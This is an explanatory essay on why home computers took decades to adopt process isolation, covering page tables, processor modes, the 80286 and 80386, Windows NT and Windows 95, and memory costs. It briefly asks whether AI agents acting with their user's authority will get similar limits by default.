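# Why home computers took decades to isolate programs from one another, and what that predicts for AI agents

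## What process isolation is, and when home computers got it

Under process isolation, a mechanism outside a program limits what that program can read or change in other programs and in the system that runs them. Engineers built it into large shared computers at the start of the 1960s. Most home computers lacked it until 2001, when Apple released Mac OS X and Microsoft released Windows XP. Without it, one faulty program could overwrite other programs' memory and crash the whole computer. In its course notes on operating systems, Gordon College cites early Windows and the Macintosh before OS X as systems where such crashes were common.

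Microsoft and Intel knew about process isolation well before it reached home computers, so ignorance does not explain the gap. Microsoft sold a version of Unix, an operating system that isolates programs, in its early years. Intel put the necessary circuits into a processor for personal computers in 1982. The protection that reached homes in 2001 was only half of what the shared machines had, because most people still ran every program with full control of the computer. Microsoft did not change that default until Windows Vista, which went on sale to consumers in 2007.

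### How a processor stops a forbidden access

A program on a disk is a file. When someone starts it, the operating system copies its instructions into memory, sets aside room for its data and has the processor start at the first instruction. A process is the running program together with the memory and other resources the operating system has given it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and runs with full control of the hardware. When processes are isolated, each one needs the kernel's permission before it touches another process's memory, the disk or the hardware settings, according to the textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction*.

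The practical way to enforce this is to let programs run directly on the processor and build the checks into the hardware. The chapter starts with a safe but terribly slow alternative, in which the kernel reads each instruction, checks that the program is allowed to run it, and carries it out on the program's behalf. Most instructions, such as adding two numbers, are harmless and don't need the kernel to step in.

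Most of the checking concerns memory, which is a long row of numbered bytes. On a machine with protection, the numbers a program uses are not the real ones. The processor translates each address in the program (a virtual address) into a location in the memory chips (a physical address), and it does so through a page table, a list that the kernel normally keeps separately for each process. The Arpaci-Dusseaus (2019), in *Paging*, work through the translation on an absurdly small machine. The program has 64 bytes of addresses, divided into four pages of 16 bytes each. The physical memory has 128 bytes, divided into eight frames of the same size. The page table puts page 0 in frame 3 and page 1 in frame 7. Now the program asks for the byte at address 21:

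1. The processor splits the address in two. In binary, 21 is 010101. The first two digits, 01, are the page number, and the last four, 0101, are the position within the page.
2. It looks up page 1 in the table of the running process and finds frame 7.
3. It checks the bits stored beside that entry. One records whether the page is valid at all; others record whether the program may read it, write to it or execute it.
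4. If the checks pass, it joins the frame number, 111, to the unchanged position, 0101. The result is 1110101, or 117, and the processor fetches the byte from there.

If the check in step 3 fails, the processor abandons the access and jumps to a routine in the kernel. This event is called a fault, and the kernel usually ends the program.

Intel's 80386, the 1985 processor that made all this available on ordinary PCs, works the same way with larger numbers. Its pages hold 4,096 bytes, and its table has two levels, a directory of tables and the tables themselves, according to the section *Page Translation* in Intel's manual. One register holds the address of the current directory, so the kernel can replace one process's entire memory mapping with another's by changing that register. According to the manual's chapter *Protection*, the processor makes every check before the memory operation begins,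 so a forbidden write never happens and nothing has to be undone.

### One stray write, with and without protection

Suppose the same toy machine runs two programs, a letter writer and an accounts program. The letter writer has two pages, 0 and 1, and the kernel has marked its pages 2 and 3 invalid. The accounts program keeps its figures in physical frame 2 (bytes 32 to 47). A bug makes the letter writer miscalculate where the next character belongs and write it to address 40.

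Without protection, address 40 means physical byte 40, so the character overwrites the ninth byte of the accounts. The letter-writing program keeps running with no visible problem. Some time later the accounts program crashes or adds up a column and gets nonsense, and its owner reasonably blames the accounts program. In *Protection*, Intel gives this delay as a reason for checking in hardware, because without the check an error shows up only when the damaged module malfunctions, and by then the cause is hard to find.

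A stray write to address 5 would have been worse, because that address is in frame 0, which holds the toy machine's operating system. Stray writes to low addresses were also dangerous on a real IBM PC running MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system of the 1980s, because the lowest bytes of memory held the list of routines the processor jumped to whenever the clock ticked or someone pressed a key.

With protection, the processor splits address 40 (101000 in binary) into page 2, position 8. The letter writer's table has no valid entry for page 2, so the processor raises a fault and the kernel stops the program. The user loses an unsaved letter but keeps the accounts. The letter writer could not have reached the accounts through any address, because no entry in its table points to frame 2.

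Page tables don't stop a program from ruining its own data. If the bug had sent the character to address 21, every check would have passed and the write would have gone to physical byte 117, which belongs to the letter writer. But page tables do keep the damage inside the program that has the bug, which is most of what matters to somebody with five documents open.

### Why the table needs two modes

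The page table is itself just data in memory. A program that could edit its table, or point the processor at a table of its own making, could give itself the whole machine. So the processor needs at least two modes. In kernel mode it carries out any instruction. In user mode, where ordinary programs run, it blocks the dangerous ones. On the 80386, only code at the highest of four privilege levels may load the register that holds the table's address, and the kernel can mark its own pages so that user programs can neither read nor write them. (Four levels turned out to be more than anyone wanted. The textbook's authors knew of no use of the middle ones in Windows, Linux or the Macintosh system.)

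Devices need the same treatment. *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) points out that if any program could send its own commands to the disk, it could read or write the entire disk, and file permissions would be worthless.

But programs do need files, so they request them from the kernel through system calls. To open a file, a program executes a special instruction, called a trap, which simultaneously switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an address that the kernel chose when the machine started. The program supplies a number for the service it needs and details such as the file's name. It cannot choose the address, because it might then skip a permission check by jumping just past it. The kernel examines the request, does the work if the rules allow it, and returns to the program in user mode, which completes the system call.

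The last piece of hardware is a timer. The kernel doesn't run while a program is running, and a program stuck in an endless loop never makes a system call that would return control to it. The timer interrupts the processor every few milliseconds and returns control to the kernel, which can then run something else. Early versions of the Macintosh system relied on programs to give up the processor voluntarily, so when one got stuck, the user had to restart the computer.

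### Protected memory and privilege separation

"Isolation" can mean protected memory or privilege separation, which reached home computers years apart. With protected memory, the processor uses page tables to block a program from memory it was not given. Privilege separation divides authority over the machine among users, programs or parts of programs. Its guiding rule, least privilege, is that a program should have only the authority its task needs.

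Suppose the letter-writing program has no bugs, but its author is a thief. It never touches the accounts program's memory, so every page-table check passes. Instead, it makes a system call to open the accounts file on the disk and copy its contents. Whether the theft succeeds depends on what authority the kernel gives the letter-writing program. If every program runs with the full powers of the machine's owner, the kernel opens the file. A typical home user of Windows XP was in roughly that position.

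CTSS, MIT's time-sharing system of the 1960s, had a real failure of this sort. CTSS let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals, and its hardware kept their programs apart. Van Vleck (2025), in *The IBM 7094 and CTSS*, recalls a Friday in 1966 when everyone who logged in saw everyone else's password. An administrator had been editing files, the editor used one fixed name for its temporary copy, and the password list had changed places with the message of the day. Every program had stayed within its own memory, but the system displayed a file containing information that users had no right to see.

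Protected memory had to come before dependable privilege separation, because a program that can write anywhere in memory can overwrite the kernel's record of what that program may do. A system can still have protected memory with hardly any privilege separation, as home PCs did after 2001.

The two also addressed different problems. Intel sold protection to PC designers as a remedy for bugs. The *Protection* chapter of its manual for the 80286, the 80386's predecessor, presents the feature as a way to shorten software development and improve reliability. The corresponding chapter for the 80386 gives the purpose as helping to "detect and identify bugs", with no mention of malicious programs, and adds that designers may use the mechanisms or ignore them. Privilege separation mostly guards against programs from people the user has no reason to trust, and home users had few such programs to worry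 about until their machines went online.

### The dates

Isolation began on computers that strangers shared. A faulty program could do damage even on a computer that ran one job at a time. Harvey Mudd College's *Foundational OS History* describes one that writes over the next program waiting on the tape. Around 1961, operators began to hold several programs in memory together, so that one could compute while another waited for a tape or a printer. A fault in one program could then affect all the others. Burroughs's MCP operating system for the B5000 computer dates from 1961, and Manchester University's Atlas, which introduced paging and the system call, followed in 1962.

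CTSS is the best documented of the early cases, and its developers found that they needed isolation. When the MIT team demonstrated the system in November 1961, on an IBM 709, it kept only one user's program in memory at a time and moved the others out to tape. This protected users from one another but used a great deal of tape. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) listed interference between programs first among the hardware problems and called for "some form of memory protection mode". IBM supplied one as a special order for MIT's newer machines. According to Van Vleck, the additions were a timer, registers that marked the boundaries of a user's memory, and a second mode in which many instructions, including all input and output, trapped to the supervisor (later called the kernel).

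Limited service for MIT users began in May 1963. The 1962 paper suggests that the system was already running on the newer IBM 7090, but the IEEE Computer Society's *Fernando Jose Corbató* dates that to the autumn. An error of a few months hardly matters over four decades, but it is a reason to treat "first" dates from this period as approximate.

Planning for a successor, Multics, started in 1964 (Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, *Multics*). Ken Thompson, who had worked on Multics at Bell Labs, then wrote a stripped-down system for a small, unused computer, and this system grew into Unix.

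*A History of Operating Systems*, InformIT's excerpt from Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook, describes how each new class of computer started without protection hardware and acquired it later. This happened first with mainframes, then with minicomputers, even though mainframes had protection by then, and again with microcomputers, the first of which had about 4 kilobytes of memory. Tanenbaum argues that the available hardware dictated the software. That seems right for the 1970s, but it fits the years after 1985 much less well, because by then protection hardware was on sale and the software most people ran made little use of it.

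| Date | System | What it brought | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Burroughs B5000 with MCP | Several programs in memory, with hardware checks on the bounds of data | Large organisations |
| 1962 | Atlas | Paging and system calls | Manchester University at first |
| 1963 | CTSS in limited service | Memory boundaries, two modes and a timer | MIT |
| 1969 | Multics in service | Graded levels of privilege, with access rights on each piece of memory | Eventually about 80 sites |
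| Early 1970s | Unix on minicomputers with memory protection | Isolated processes, ordinary accounts and one all-powerful account | Bell Labs, then universities |
| 1982 | Intel 80286 | Protection inside a PC processor | Buyers of IBM's PC/AT from 1984; MS-DOS left it unused |
| 1985 | Intel 80386 | Paging added to that protection | PC buyers from 1986, at business prices |
| 1993 | Windows NT | Protected memory and separate accounts, always on | Mainly offices |
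| 1995 | Windows 95 | Partial protection, with some memory still shared between programs | Homes |
| 2001 | Mac OS X (March) and Windows XP (October) | Protected memory for every user | Homes |
| 2007 | Windows Vista on sale to consumers | Permission prompts before a program could use full control | Homes |

InformIT's history dates the PC/AT to 1983, but the usual date is 1984. The table also leaves out systems that a determined buyer could have installed at home. IBM and Microsoft's OS/2 offered protected memory on PCs from 1987, and Linux did so from the early 1990s. Neither was what a household got when it bought a computer and changed nothing. Adoption here means that isolation is the default, which is what a product does for a user who leaves the settings alone.

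### How late was it?

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. One could count from 1962, the year of Atlas and a reasonable date for when engineers knew the mechanism. One could also count from 1985, when the 80386 brought the hardware to the kind of machine that homes would buy, or from 1993, when Microsoft began selling Windows NT, the first in its Windows line to have protection on by default.

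| Clock starts | Years to protected memory at home (2001) | Years to limits on everyday authority at home (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism known (Atlas, 1962) | 39 | 45 |
| Hardware in PCs (80386, 1985) | 16 | 22 |
| On by default in a PC product (Windows NT, 1993) | 8 | 14 |

The 39-year figure is the least informative, because hardly any home computers existed for about the first fifteen of those years, and for several more their chips could not isolate programs from one another.

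The 16-year figure is better evidence of neglect, because it covers a period when the circuits existed and mass-market software used them partly or not at all. It somewhat overstates the neglect, since few households owned an 80386 in 1986. Counting from the 80286 would make it 19 years, but that chip had no paging and could not easily switch back to running older programs, so the 80386 is a fairer starting point.

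The eight-year delay after 1993 is the hardest to excuse, because Microsoft already had a finished product that isolated programs. According to InformIT, the company expected the first version of NT to replace MS-DOS and every other version of Windows, but NT caught on only with version 4.0, mostly on corporate networks. Microsoft then intended Windows 2000, the next version of NT, to replace the home line as well, but home users got Windows Me, another release of the old design. The delay is 14 years if counted from OS/2.

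All of these figures count only up to a release date, so they understate how long home users waited for isolation. A family that bought a PC with Windows 98 in 1999 still had Windows 98 when XP came out, and kept it until someone paid for an upgrade or a new machine.

### The question about AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program that produces text) repeatedly calls tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or an email account, to reach a goal. It usually acts with the authority of the person who started it, so it may be able to open, send or delete anything that person can.

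Page tables, processor modes and user accounts were all decades old when the first such agents appeared, so for ordinary programs the delay between knowing how to isolate them and doing it ended long ago. It is still unclear whether the agents that most people use will have tight limits on their authority by default, or whether those limits will again arrive many years after they become possible. The answer depends on what held home computers back and how much of it applies to agents.

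## The cost in processors, memory and speed

The simplest explanation for the delay is that households could not afford isolation. This is true of the first home computers, because their processors lacked the circuits for it. The explanation is weaker after 1985, when those circuits were on sale and isolation otherwise required only extra memory and some loss of speed.

### Processors without protection

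The IBM PC of 1981 used Intel's 8088, which could address 1 megabyte of memory. A program specified a byte with two numbers, a segment and an offset, and the processor multiplied the segment by 16 and added the offset. Segment 4,096 with offset 5, for example, meant physical byte 65,541. The processor did not check whether a program was allowed to use an address, so any program could reach every byte in the machine. Because the chip had only one mode, a program could also run any instruction, including the ones that control the disk. An operating system for the 8088 therefore had no way to enforce its rules on programs.

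Motorola's 68000, the processor in Apple's Lisa and Macintosh, had a user mode and a kernel mode (which Motorola called supervisor mode), but it did not translate addresses or check memory accesses. A manufacturer that wanted protected memory had to add circuits outside the processor. Motorola had no suitable chip ready, so Apple's engineers designed their own circuits for the Lisa.

The Lisa went on sale in January 1983 for $9,995. The Macintosh followed a year later at $2,495, without protected memory. Its system ran every program in supervisor mode, so it didn't use even the protection that the 68000 had. Much of the $7,500 difference paid for things other than isolation, including a larger screen and 1 megabyte of memory, eight times as much as the Macintosh had. *Storage Trends* (2002), lecture slides with prices from old issues of *Byte* and *PC Magazine*, lists a megabyte at $8,000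 in 1980 and $880 in 1985. If the price fell by the same percentage each year, a megabyte cost about $2,100 in 1983, so the Lisa's memory alone would have cost a retail customer nearly as much as a whole Macintosh.

A better comparison came in January 1985, when Apple renamed the last Lisa model the Macintosh XL and sold it for $3,995 with 512 kilobytes of memory and a 10-megabyte hard disk. The Macintosh 512K, with the same memory but no hard disk, had launched four months earlier at $3,195. The XL's protection circuits therefore probably added little to its price, although Apple dropped the XL within four months and may just have been clearing its stock. The XL came with software that let it run the Macintosh system, which didn't isolate programs even on a machine with protection circuits.

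### The 80286 and the 80386

Intel's 80286 started up in real mode, in which it behaved like a fast 8088. An operating system could then switch it to protected mode, which allowed up to 16 megabytes of memory. In protected mode, a segment number referred to an entry in a table that the kernel controlled, rather than directly to a location in memory. The entry recorded where the segment began, how long it was and what the program could do with it.

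MS-DOS programs were poorly suited to protected mode. On an 8088, a program that wanted to move 64 kilobytes forward in memory could add 4,096 to its segment number. In protected mode, the resulting number referred to an unrelated table entry or to none, and the processor raised a fault. Programs that sent commands directly to the hardware also failed. Even programs that obeyed the rules ran more slowly if they handled a lot of data, because each change of segment now took the processor many tens of cycles.

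To run new programs in protected mode and old ones in real mode, an operating system had to reset the processor each time it switched back to real mode. *Doing Windows, Part 4*, a history of IBM's partnership with Microsoft, explains that Intel's engineers had largely designed the chip before the IBM PC created a mass of software worth preserving, and that they expected people to start the machine in one mode and stay there. For the PC/AT, IBM's engineers had the keyboard controller reset the processor, which then used saved information to resume where it had left off. This was slow, and while an old program ran in real mode, nothing protected the rest of memory from it.

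The 80386 removed both obstacles in 1985. It could leave protected mode without a reset, and it added virtual 8086 mode for old programs. In this mode, the processor calculated addresses as the 8088 did, and a program appeared to have a megabyte to itself, while page tables mapped that megabyte to wherever the kernel chose. Several MS-DOS programs could run side by side, each in its own megabyte. If one tried to operate a device directly, the processor could hand control to the kernel, which took some time. Intel had asked software companies what they needed, and this was largely what Microsoft had requested.

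The 80386 took a few years to become common. *Doing Windows, Part 4* reports that in 1986 IBM did not expect to sell a machine with the chip until about 1988, or to sell many until a year or two later. Compaq shipped one in September 1986, but IBM's forecast for large sales was about right, since *Storage Trends* lists the 80386 as the representative processor of 1990. The lack of a suitable processor therefore explains the delay up to about 1990, but very little of it afterwards.

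### How much memory Windows NT needed

Memory remained a real obstacle for longer. Microsoft's *Why wasn't the Windows 95 shell prototyped on Windows NT?* (2012), a recollection by a programmer who worked on Windows 95, gives these requirements:

| System | Minimum memory | Recommended memory | Isolation between programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 3.1 | 2 MB | 4 MB | Hardly any |
| Windows 95 | 4 MB | 8 MB | Partial |
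| Windows NT 3.1 | 12 MB | 16 MB | Yes |

The expense of memory was one reason the Windows 95 team decided against building the new desktop on NT. The team worked on machines close to the size recommended for customers, so that the programmers would experience any slowness themselves. After Windows 3.1, most of these machines had 4 megabytes of memory, and NT required at least three times that.

Microsoft's *Windows 95 and Windows NT Workstation Product Comparison* (1996) gave similar figures, recommending 8 megabytes of memory for Windows 95 and 16 for NT, with typical disk space of 40 and 90 megabytes. It listed only NT as completely protected from faulty programs, and advised businesses to choose it where a crash would be costly. NT also needed a better processor. Microsoft's *Windows 95 Installation Requirements* specified a 386, while ITPro Today's *Comparing Windows 95, Windows NT 3.51,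 and Windows NT 4.0* gave a 486 as the minimum for NT.

Isolation accounts for little of the memory NT needs. On an 80386, a small program needs one page directory and at least one page table, each 4 kilobytes long. Ten such programs need about 80 kilobytes, or 1 percent of an 8-megabyte machine's memory. Programs that scatter their data across many addresses need more tables, but even several times that amount is a small fraction of 8 megabytes.

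File sizes also suggest that isolation accounted for only part of Windows NT's size. *The Measured Performance of Personal Computer Operating Systems* (Chen, Endo and colleagues, 1995) lists the main components of three systems. NT's core was about 0.75 megabytes, and the part that provided windows and the Windows programming interface was 4.2. NetBSD, a free version of Unix that isolates programs, had a kernel of 0.6 megabytes. The main components of Windows for Workgroups, a version of Windows 3.1 with networking, totaled 1.35. File size is only a rough guide to memory use, and some of NT's bulk came from running its interface as a separate, protected program. But NT also supported several families of software and larger character sets, which isolation does not require. IBM's OS/2 Warp had protected memory and, according to a reseller's chart in OS2World's *Chart this*, the same 4-megabyte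 minimum as Windows 95.

So a leaner isolating system was possible. For Microsoft's customers, though, isolation meant NT, and they had to buy the memory that NT needed.

### What the extra memory cost

The table below compares the price of the extra memory with the price of a computer. In 1993 the alternative to NT was Windows 3.1, and the recommended memory for NT was 12 megabytes higher. For the later years the alternative is Windows 95, and the difference is 8 megabytes. Memory prices come from *Storage Trends*. Computer prices are averages across desktop models from *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, 2000).

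| Year | Extra memory for NT | Price per MB | Extra cost | Average desktop | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 12 MB | about $49 | about $590 | $2,527 | 23% |
| 1995 | 8 MB | $30 | $240 | $2,150 | 11% |
| 2000 | 8 MB | $1 | $8 | $1,255 (1999) | 0.6% |

The 1993 memory price is an estimate that assumes a steady fall from $100 a megabyte in 1990 to $30 in 1995. It may be too high. Knight (2000), in *Newer Macs, Less Costly RAM*, remembers paying $77 for a megabyte around 1990. On a forum for old PCs, BitWrangler and rasz_pl disagree about late 1994. One recalls about $100 a megabyte, and the other lists 8 megabytes at $300, or $37.50 a megabyte. At that price, the 1993 share would fall to 18 percent.

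The computer prices are probably higher than home buyers paid, because Berndt and colleagues averaged list prices and gave every model equal weight, regardless of how many sold. Miles (1998), in *Average PC price below $1,300*, reported that the average desktop in American shops sold for $1,836 in January 1996. At that price, $240 of memory is 13 percent of the price of the computer. Even with these corrections, the extra memory was a serious expense in 1993, an annoying one in 1995 and trivial by 2000.

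The figure for 2000 understates the cost of running NT, because its real memory needs had grown. Indiana University's *For Windows NT 4.0 Workstation, how much memory do I need?* advised at least 64 megabytes for anyone running several programs. That much cost about $50 in May 2000 (McCormick, 2000, *When it comes to computer prices, the cost of components is the most important factor*). Even if the buyer had to pay for all of it, the cost would have been 4 percent of the price of an average desktop.

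By about 1997, a new home computer would usually have had enough memory for NT, whether or not its buyer cared about isolation. In Berndt and colleagues' data, the average desktop model had 4 megabytes in 1993 and 8.6 in 1995, about what Microsoft recommended for its home systems. It had 17 megabytes in 1996, just above Microsoft's recommendation for NT, and 70 in 1999, enough by Indiana University's standard as well. Expensive models pull these averages up, so cheap home computers probably reached each level a year or so later.

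### What isolation cost in speed

Isolation also takes processor time. Looking up every address in a page table would be very slow, so the processor keeps a short list of recent translations. When an address is missing from the list, the processor must fetch the translation from memory. On Intel-type processors of the period, switching to another program's page table emptied most of the list. System calls also add time, because moving into kernel mode and back takes longer than an ordinary jump within a program.

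These costs are hard to measure on a normal system because nobody can switch its isolation off. *Deconstructing Process Isolation* (Aiken, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2006) measured them on Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research that could isolate programs without hardware protection. Singularity accepted only programs written in a language whose rules prevent them from making up memory addresses. A compiler checked those rules before a program ran and added a few checks for the program to perform while running. The researchers could turn on hardware protection one layer at a time and run the same programs on the same machine, a 1.8-gigahertz AMD Athlon 64.

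One test read 50,000 files. Each read passed between the test program, the file system and the disk driver, all of which were separate processes. The slowdowns, as a share of the running time without hardware protection, were:

| Layer of hardware protection | Added time |
|---|---|
| Translating addresses through page tables | 6.3% |
| Giving the test program its own page table | 12.6% |
| Running the test program in user mode | 14.0% |
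| All three | 33.0% |

The full set added 25.1 percent overhead compared with the version that already translated addresses. The paper's headline figure of 25 to 33 percent comes from these two totals. The software checks added much less overhead. Without them, the test used 4.7 percent fewer cycles.

In the second test, by contrast, hardware protection slowed a compiler working alone on a large job by only about 2.5 percent, nearly all of it from address translation. The software checks slowed it by 4.5 percent. How much isolation slows a computer depends heavily on how often programs call the kernel or each other. Typing a letter in 1990 was probably closer to the compiler test than to the file test.

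These numbers put only a loose bound on the overhead in 1990, because the hardware had changed so much. In *Storage Trends*, a 386 of 1990 completed a cycle in 50 nanoseconds and its memory took 100 to respond, a wait of two cycles. By 2000 the wait was nearly 40 cycles, so a missing translation wasted far less of the processor's time in 1990. A home system would also have divided its work among fewer processes than Singularity did. On the other hand, the 386 lacked the Athlon's special fast instructions for entering and leaving the kernel. The 2006 figures don't show which of these differences had the larger effect.

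Home users in 1990 also couldn't use the low-overhead software method, because their programs were written in languages that let a program write to any memory address, and someone would have had to rewrite them all.

Chen and colleagues provide evidence from closer to the time. They ran the same applications under three systems on one 90-megahertz Pentium:

| Task | Windows for Workgroups (programs share memory) | Windows NT 3.5 (isolated) | NetBSD (isolated) |
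|---|---|---|---|
| Operating buttons, menus and windows | 19.0 s | 14.9 s | 7.1 s |
| Displaying a 13-page paper | 20.3 s | 9.3 s | 16.9 s |

Windows, the system without isolation, was the slowest at both tasks. It was also the slowest in a web-server test, though each system ran different server software. Windows still contained a lot of code from the 8088 era, and one of its older system calls needed at least six changes of processor mode, each taking about 100 cycles. Home users of Windows were already losing time to mode changes without getting isolation. The researchers had thought a single shared memory might have some advantage, but they found "no convincing evidence" of one.

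This comparison is less clean than Singularity's because the three systems differed in many ways besides isolation. The test programs came from Unix, and the machine had 32 megabytes of memory, several times what a home computer had. On an 8-megabyte PC, NT would have been short of memory and spent much of its time moving data to and from the disk. A home user who tried it in 1995 could fairly have called it slow, but more memory would have fixed the problem.

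### Protection circuits that nobody used

Cost was not the only obstacle to isolation, since most people who already owned the necessary hardware still did not get it. Cotter (1995), in *OEMs*, a chapter of a book about software and the computer industry, describes millions of Macintoshes with memory-management circuits that their operating system did not use until 1991. System 7 then used the circuits to treat disk space as extra memory, but not to protect programs from one another. Cotter also says that millions of PCs were scrapped without ever running a program written for the full abilities of their processors.

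Taligent, which held the copyright with Cotter, was developing a replacement for such systems, so it had a reason to make the old ones look bad. The book also dates the Macintosh's circuits a little early. Motorola's full memory-management chip was only an option on the Macintosh II of 1987, and the circuits became standard when later models moved to the 68030, which had them built in. The main point still holds, because a Macintosh II with the optional chip could isolate programs when running A/UX, Apple's version of Unix, but did not when running the ordinary Macintosh system.

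Unused circuits are weaker evidence about memory than about processors. A 386 with 4 megabytes had everything it needed to isolate programs except enough memory to run NT, and its owner would have had to pay $590 for more at 1993 prices. The millions of machines Cotter describes show that the processor was no longer the obstacle by the early 1990s, but not that isolation was affordable.

### Which years cost can explain

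Before 1985, hardware and its price are enough to explain why home computers did not isolate programs. The processors in ordinary home computers could not do it, and a machine with hardware that could, such as the Lisa, cost as much as four Macintoshes.

Cost still explains most of the delay from 1985 to about 1990. Computers with the 80386 sold mainly to businesses, and the average desktop model of 1988 had less than 1 megabyte of memory, while OS/2 needed at least 2.5.

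Cost only partly explains the delay between 1990 and 1996. It explains why a household would not have bought Windows NT in 1993, but it explains less well why Microsoft and Apple did not build a smaller system that isolated programs, since page tables take little memory and NetBSD's kernel fitted in 0.6 megabytes.

After about 1997, cost explains almost none of the lack of isolation between programs on new home computers. Other causes therefore account for at least the last four of the sixteen years between the 80386 and Windows XP, and for part of the six years before those four.

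## Old programs that needed open access to memory

Windows 95 required at least an 80386 processor, which could fully isolate programs, but the system used that ability only in part. Microsoft left some memory open to all programs because its customers owned many older programs that would otherwise have stopped working, and because much of Windows was itself old code that needed the same access.

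### How programs come to depend on an open machine

On an MS-DOS computer, a game that wanted fast graphics wrote directly to the video card's memory. A program that had to react to every keystroke replaced the address of the system's keyboard routine, stored at the bottom of memory, with the address of its own. Programmers considered this normal. MS-DOS offered slow services or none for such jobs, and nothing stopped a program from doing them itself. Both programs fail on a system that blocks direct access to memory.

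Programs for early Windows also relied on reaching each other's memory. Pietrek (2000), in *Happy 10th Anniversary, Windows*, explains that all programs under Windows 3.0 shared one set of addresses, so one program could share data with another by giving it the data's address. A utility could also alter the code of every running program, for instance to log each file they opened. A programming magazine published a method for this in 1994, and Pietrek counts the technique among the few good things about the old design.

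Some dependence was accidental. Suppose a program asks the system for 100 bytes and mistakenly writes 104. If the next four bytes happen to be unused, nobody notices. Microsoft's *A Trip Down Memory Lane with EmulateHeap* describes old programs with many such mistakes, which ran on Windows 95 and crashed on other versions. They ran on Windows 95 because programmers in 1995 tested on it and fixed the mistakes that caused crashes there, not because it was more forgiving. The other mistakes stayed in the programs they sold.

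The maker of an operating system therefore has to run programs and see what breaks, because it can't learn from its own manuals what they need. Mozilla later had the same problem with Firefox add-ons, as did Microsoft with programs that required administrator rights.

### The four memory regions of Windows 95

Windows 95 ran two generations of software. The 16-bit programs, written for MS-DOS or for Windows 3.1 and earlier, mostly handled memory in segments of up to 64 kilobytes. The newer 32-bit programs, which also ran on Windows NT, used single long addresses that covered a range of 4 gigabytes. Microsoft's *Overview of the Windows 95 Virtual Address Space Layout* divides that range into four regions:

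| Addresses | What was there | Official access for 32-bit programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 MB | MS-DOS software and old drivers | None |
| 4 MB to 2 GB | The 32-bit program now running | Full, but only to its own memory |
| 2 to 3 GB | All 16-bit Windows programs, the main system libraries, and files mapped into memory | Reading and writing, for every program |
| 3 to 4 GB | The core of the system and its device drivers | None |

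Only the second region was private to each program. Suppose the letter writer and the accounts program from the earlier example were both 32-bit programs. When Windows switched from one to the other, it changed the page tables for this region, so if the letter writer wrote to the wrong address there, it could damage only itself.

The region from 2 to 3 gigabytes looked the same to every program, and every program could write to it. A stray write there might damage a 16-bit program or the records Windows kept of the windows on the screen. Windows 95 also used this region for mapped files, which are files whose contents the system makes appear in memory like ordinary data when a program asks. Windows NT put a mapped file in the private memory of the program that asked for it. If the accounts program had mapped its ledger on Windows 95, the letter-writing program could overwrite the figures,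 and Windows might then save the damage to disk.

Pietrek traces the shared region to the old 16-bit code. The 16-bit programs were written to have access to one another's memory, and 32-bit programs called 16-bit code constantly because Windows 95 and 98 still used it to manage windows and draw on the screen. Whenever a 32-bit program opened a menu, the processor had to switch to 16-bit code and back. Because both kinds of code shared an address space, the 16-bit code could read the menu's text in place, and the switch was fairly quick. With separate memory, Windows would have had to change page tables or copy data at each switch, on machines that were already slow.

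According to *Application Support*, part of Microsoft's documentation, 16-bit Windows programs shared one memory space, while each MS-DOS program ran in its own virtual machine, an imitation of a whole PC.

MS-DOS was also still part of Windows 95. Raymond Chen (2007), in *What was the role of MS-DOS in Windows 95?*, says it had two jobs: starting the computer and acting as a layer for old 16-bit drivers. Andrew Schulman, who had published a book on the internals of Windows 95 in 1994, thought this understated its role. He found that Windows 95 called MS-DOS for routine tasks such as getting the date and time. Even new 32-bit programs each needed a record of about 300 bytes in the first megabyte of memory, where MS-DOS could access it.

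### One million random writes

Microsoft's advertising promised that if one program failed, everything else would keep running. Schulman tested this with small programs that wrote where they shouldn't.

A one-line command in an MS-DOS window crashed all of Windows 95, along with every open program, by filling the lowest 64 kilobytes of memory with zeros. Windows had an option to protect MS-DOS memory, but turning it on did not prevent the crash. MS-DOS windows had mostly separate memory, but they all shared the part that held MS-DOS itself and the drivers loaded before Windows started.

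Another of his programs picked a million random addresses and tried to write to each. It wrote back the value it had just read there, so a successful write did no harm. When Windows blocked an access, the program caught the fault and went on to the next address.

| System | Share of writes that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Windows 95, 32-bit test, one MS-DOS window open | 0.50% |
| Windows 95, 32-bit test, six MS-DOS windows open | 1.07% |
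| Windows 95, 16-bit test | 0.26% |
| Win32s, an add-on that ran 32-bit programs on Windows 3.1, three MS-DOS windows open | 0.72% |
| OS/2 | 0.14% |
| Windows NT | 0.005% |

Half a percent of 4 gigabytes is about 20 megabytes of addresses, and 1.07 percent is about 44. Several addresses can lead to the same physical memory, so the total can exceed what the PC contains. A separate program that checked the whole range found between 25 and 60 megabytes open to writing, depending on the setup. On Windows NT, the figure is about 0.2 megabytes. Every program can write to its own data, so the NT figure may include little or nothing else.

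In the two main Windows 95 tests, five more MS-DOS windows exposed another 23 megabytes, or nearly 5 megabytes each. Schulman found that Windows 95 mapped a 4-megabyte area for each MS-DOS window into every 32-bit program, which accounts for most of the increase. At that rate, Windows 95 with three MS-DOS windows would have scored about 0.73 percent, exposing almost exactly as much memory as Win32s. Windows 95 was still an improvement because it kept 32-bit programs' private data apart, which Win32s did not.

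These percentages aren't the odds that a bug would crash the computer, because buggy writes don't land at random addresses. They typically land just past the end of a program's own data, or at a very low address because the program never set the address it was using. The contents of the exposed memory matter more than its size. Schulman's list includes the page directory, the table of routines for interrupts, the code that handled files and disks, and parts of the file cache, where Windows held data on its way to and from the disk. A program could undo the isolation of every other program by changing the page directory, and a stray write to the file cache could permanently damage files the program had never opened.

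*Doing Windows, Part 10* (2022) quotes Schulman's 1994 prediction that some of these compromises would help Windows 95 succeed, and that it would be the standard desktop system for the next five years. Windows XP replaced the Windows 95 line after six years.

### Could 32-bit programs write to low memory?

Schulman's results contradict Microsoft's description in two places. Microsoft said 32-bit programs could neither read nor write the lowest 4 megabytes of memory, but Schulman found that Windows 95 blocked only about the first 64 kilobytes. Windows stopped his 32-bit program when it tried to overwrite that area. When the program started at the first byte after that area, the computer crashed instantly. Microsoft also described the top region of memory as closed to ordinary programs, yet Schulman overwrote parts of the system's core there.

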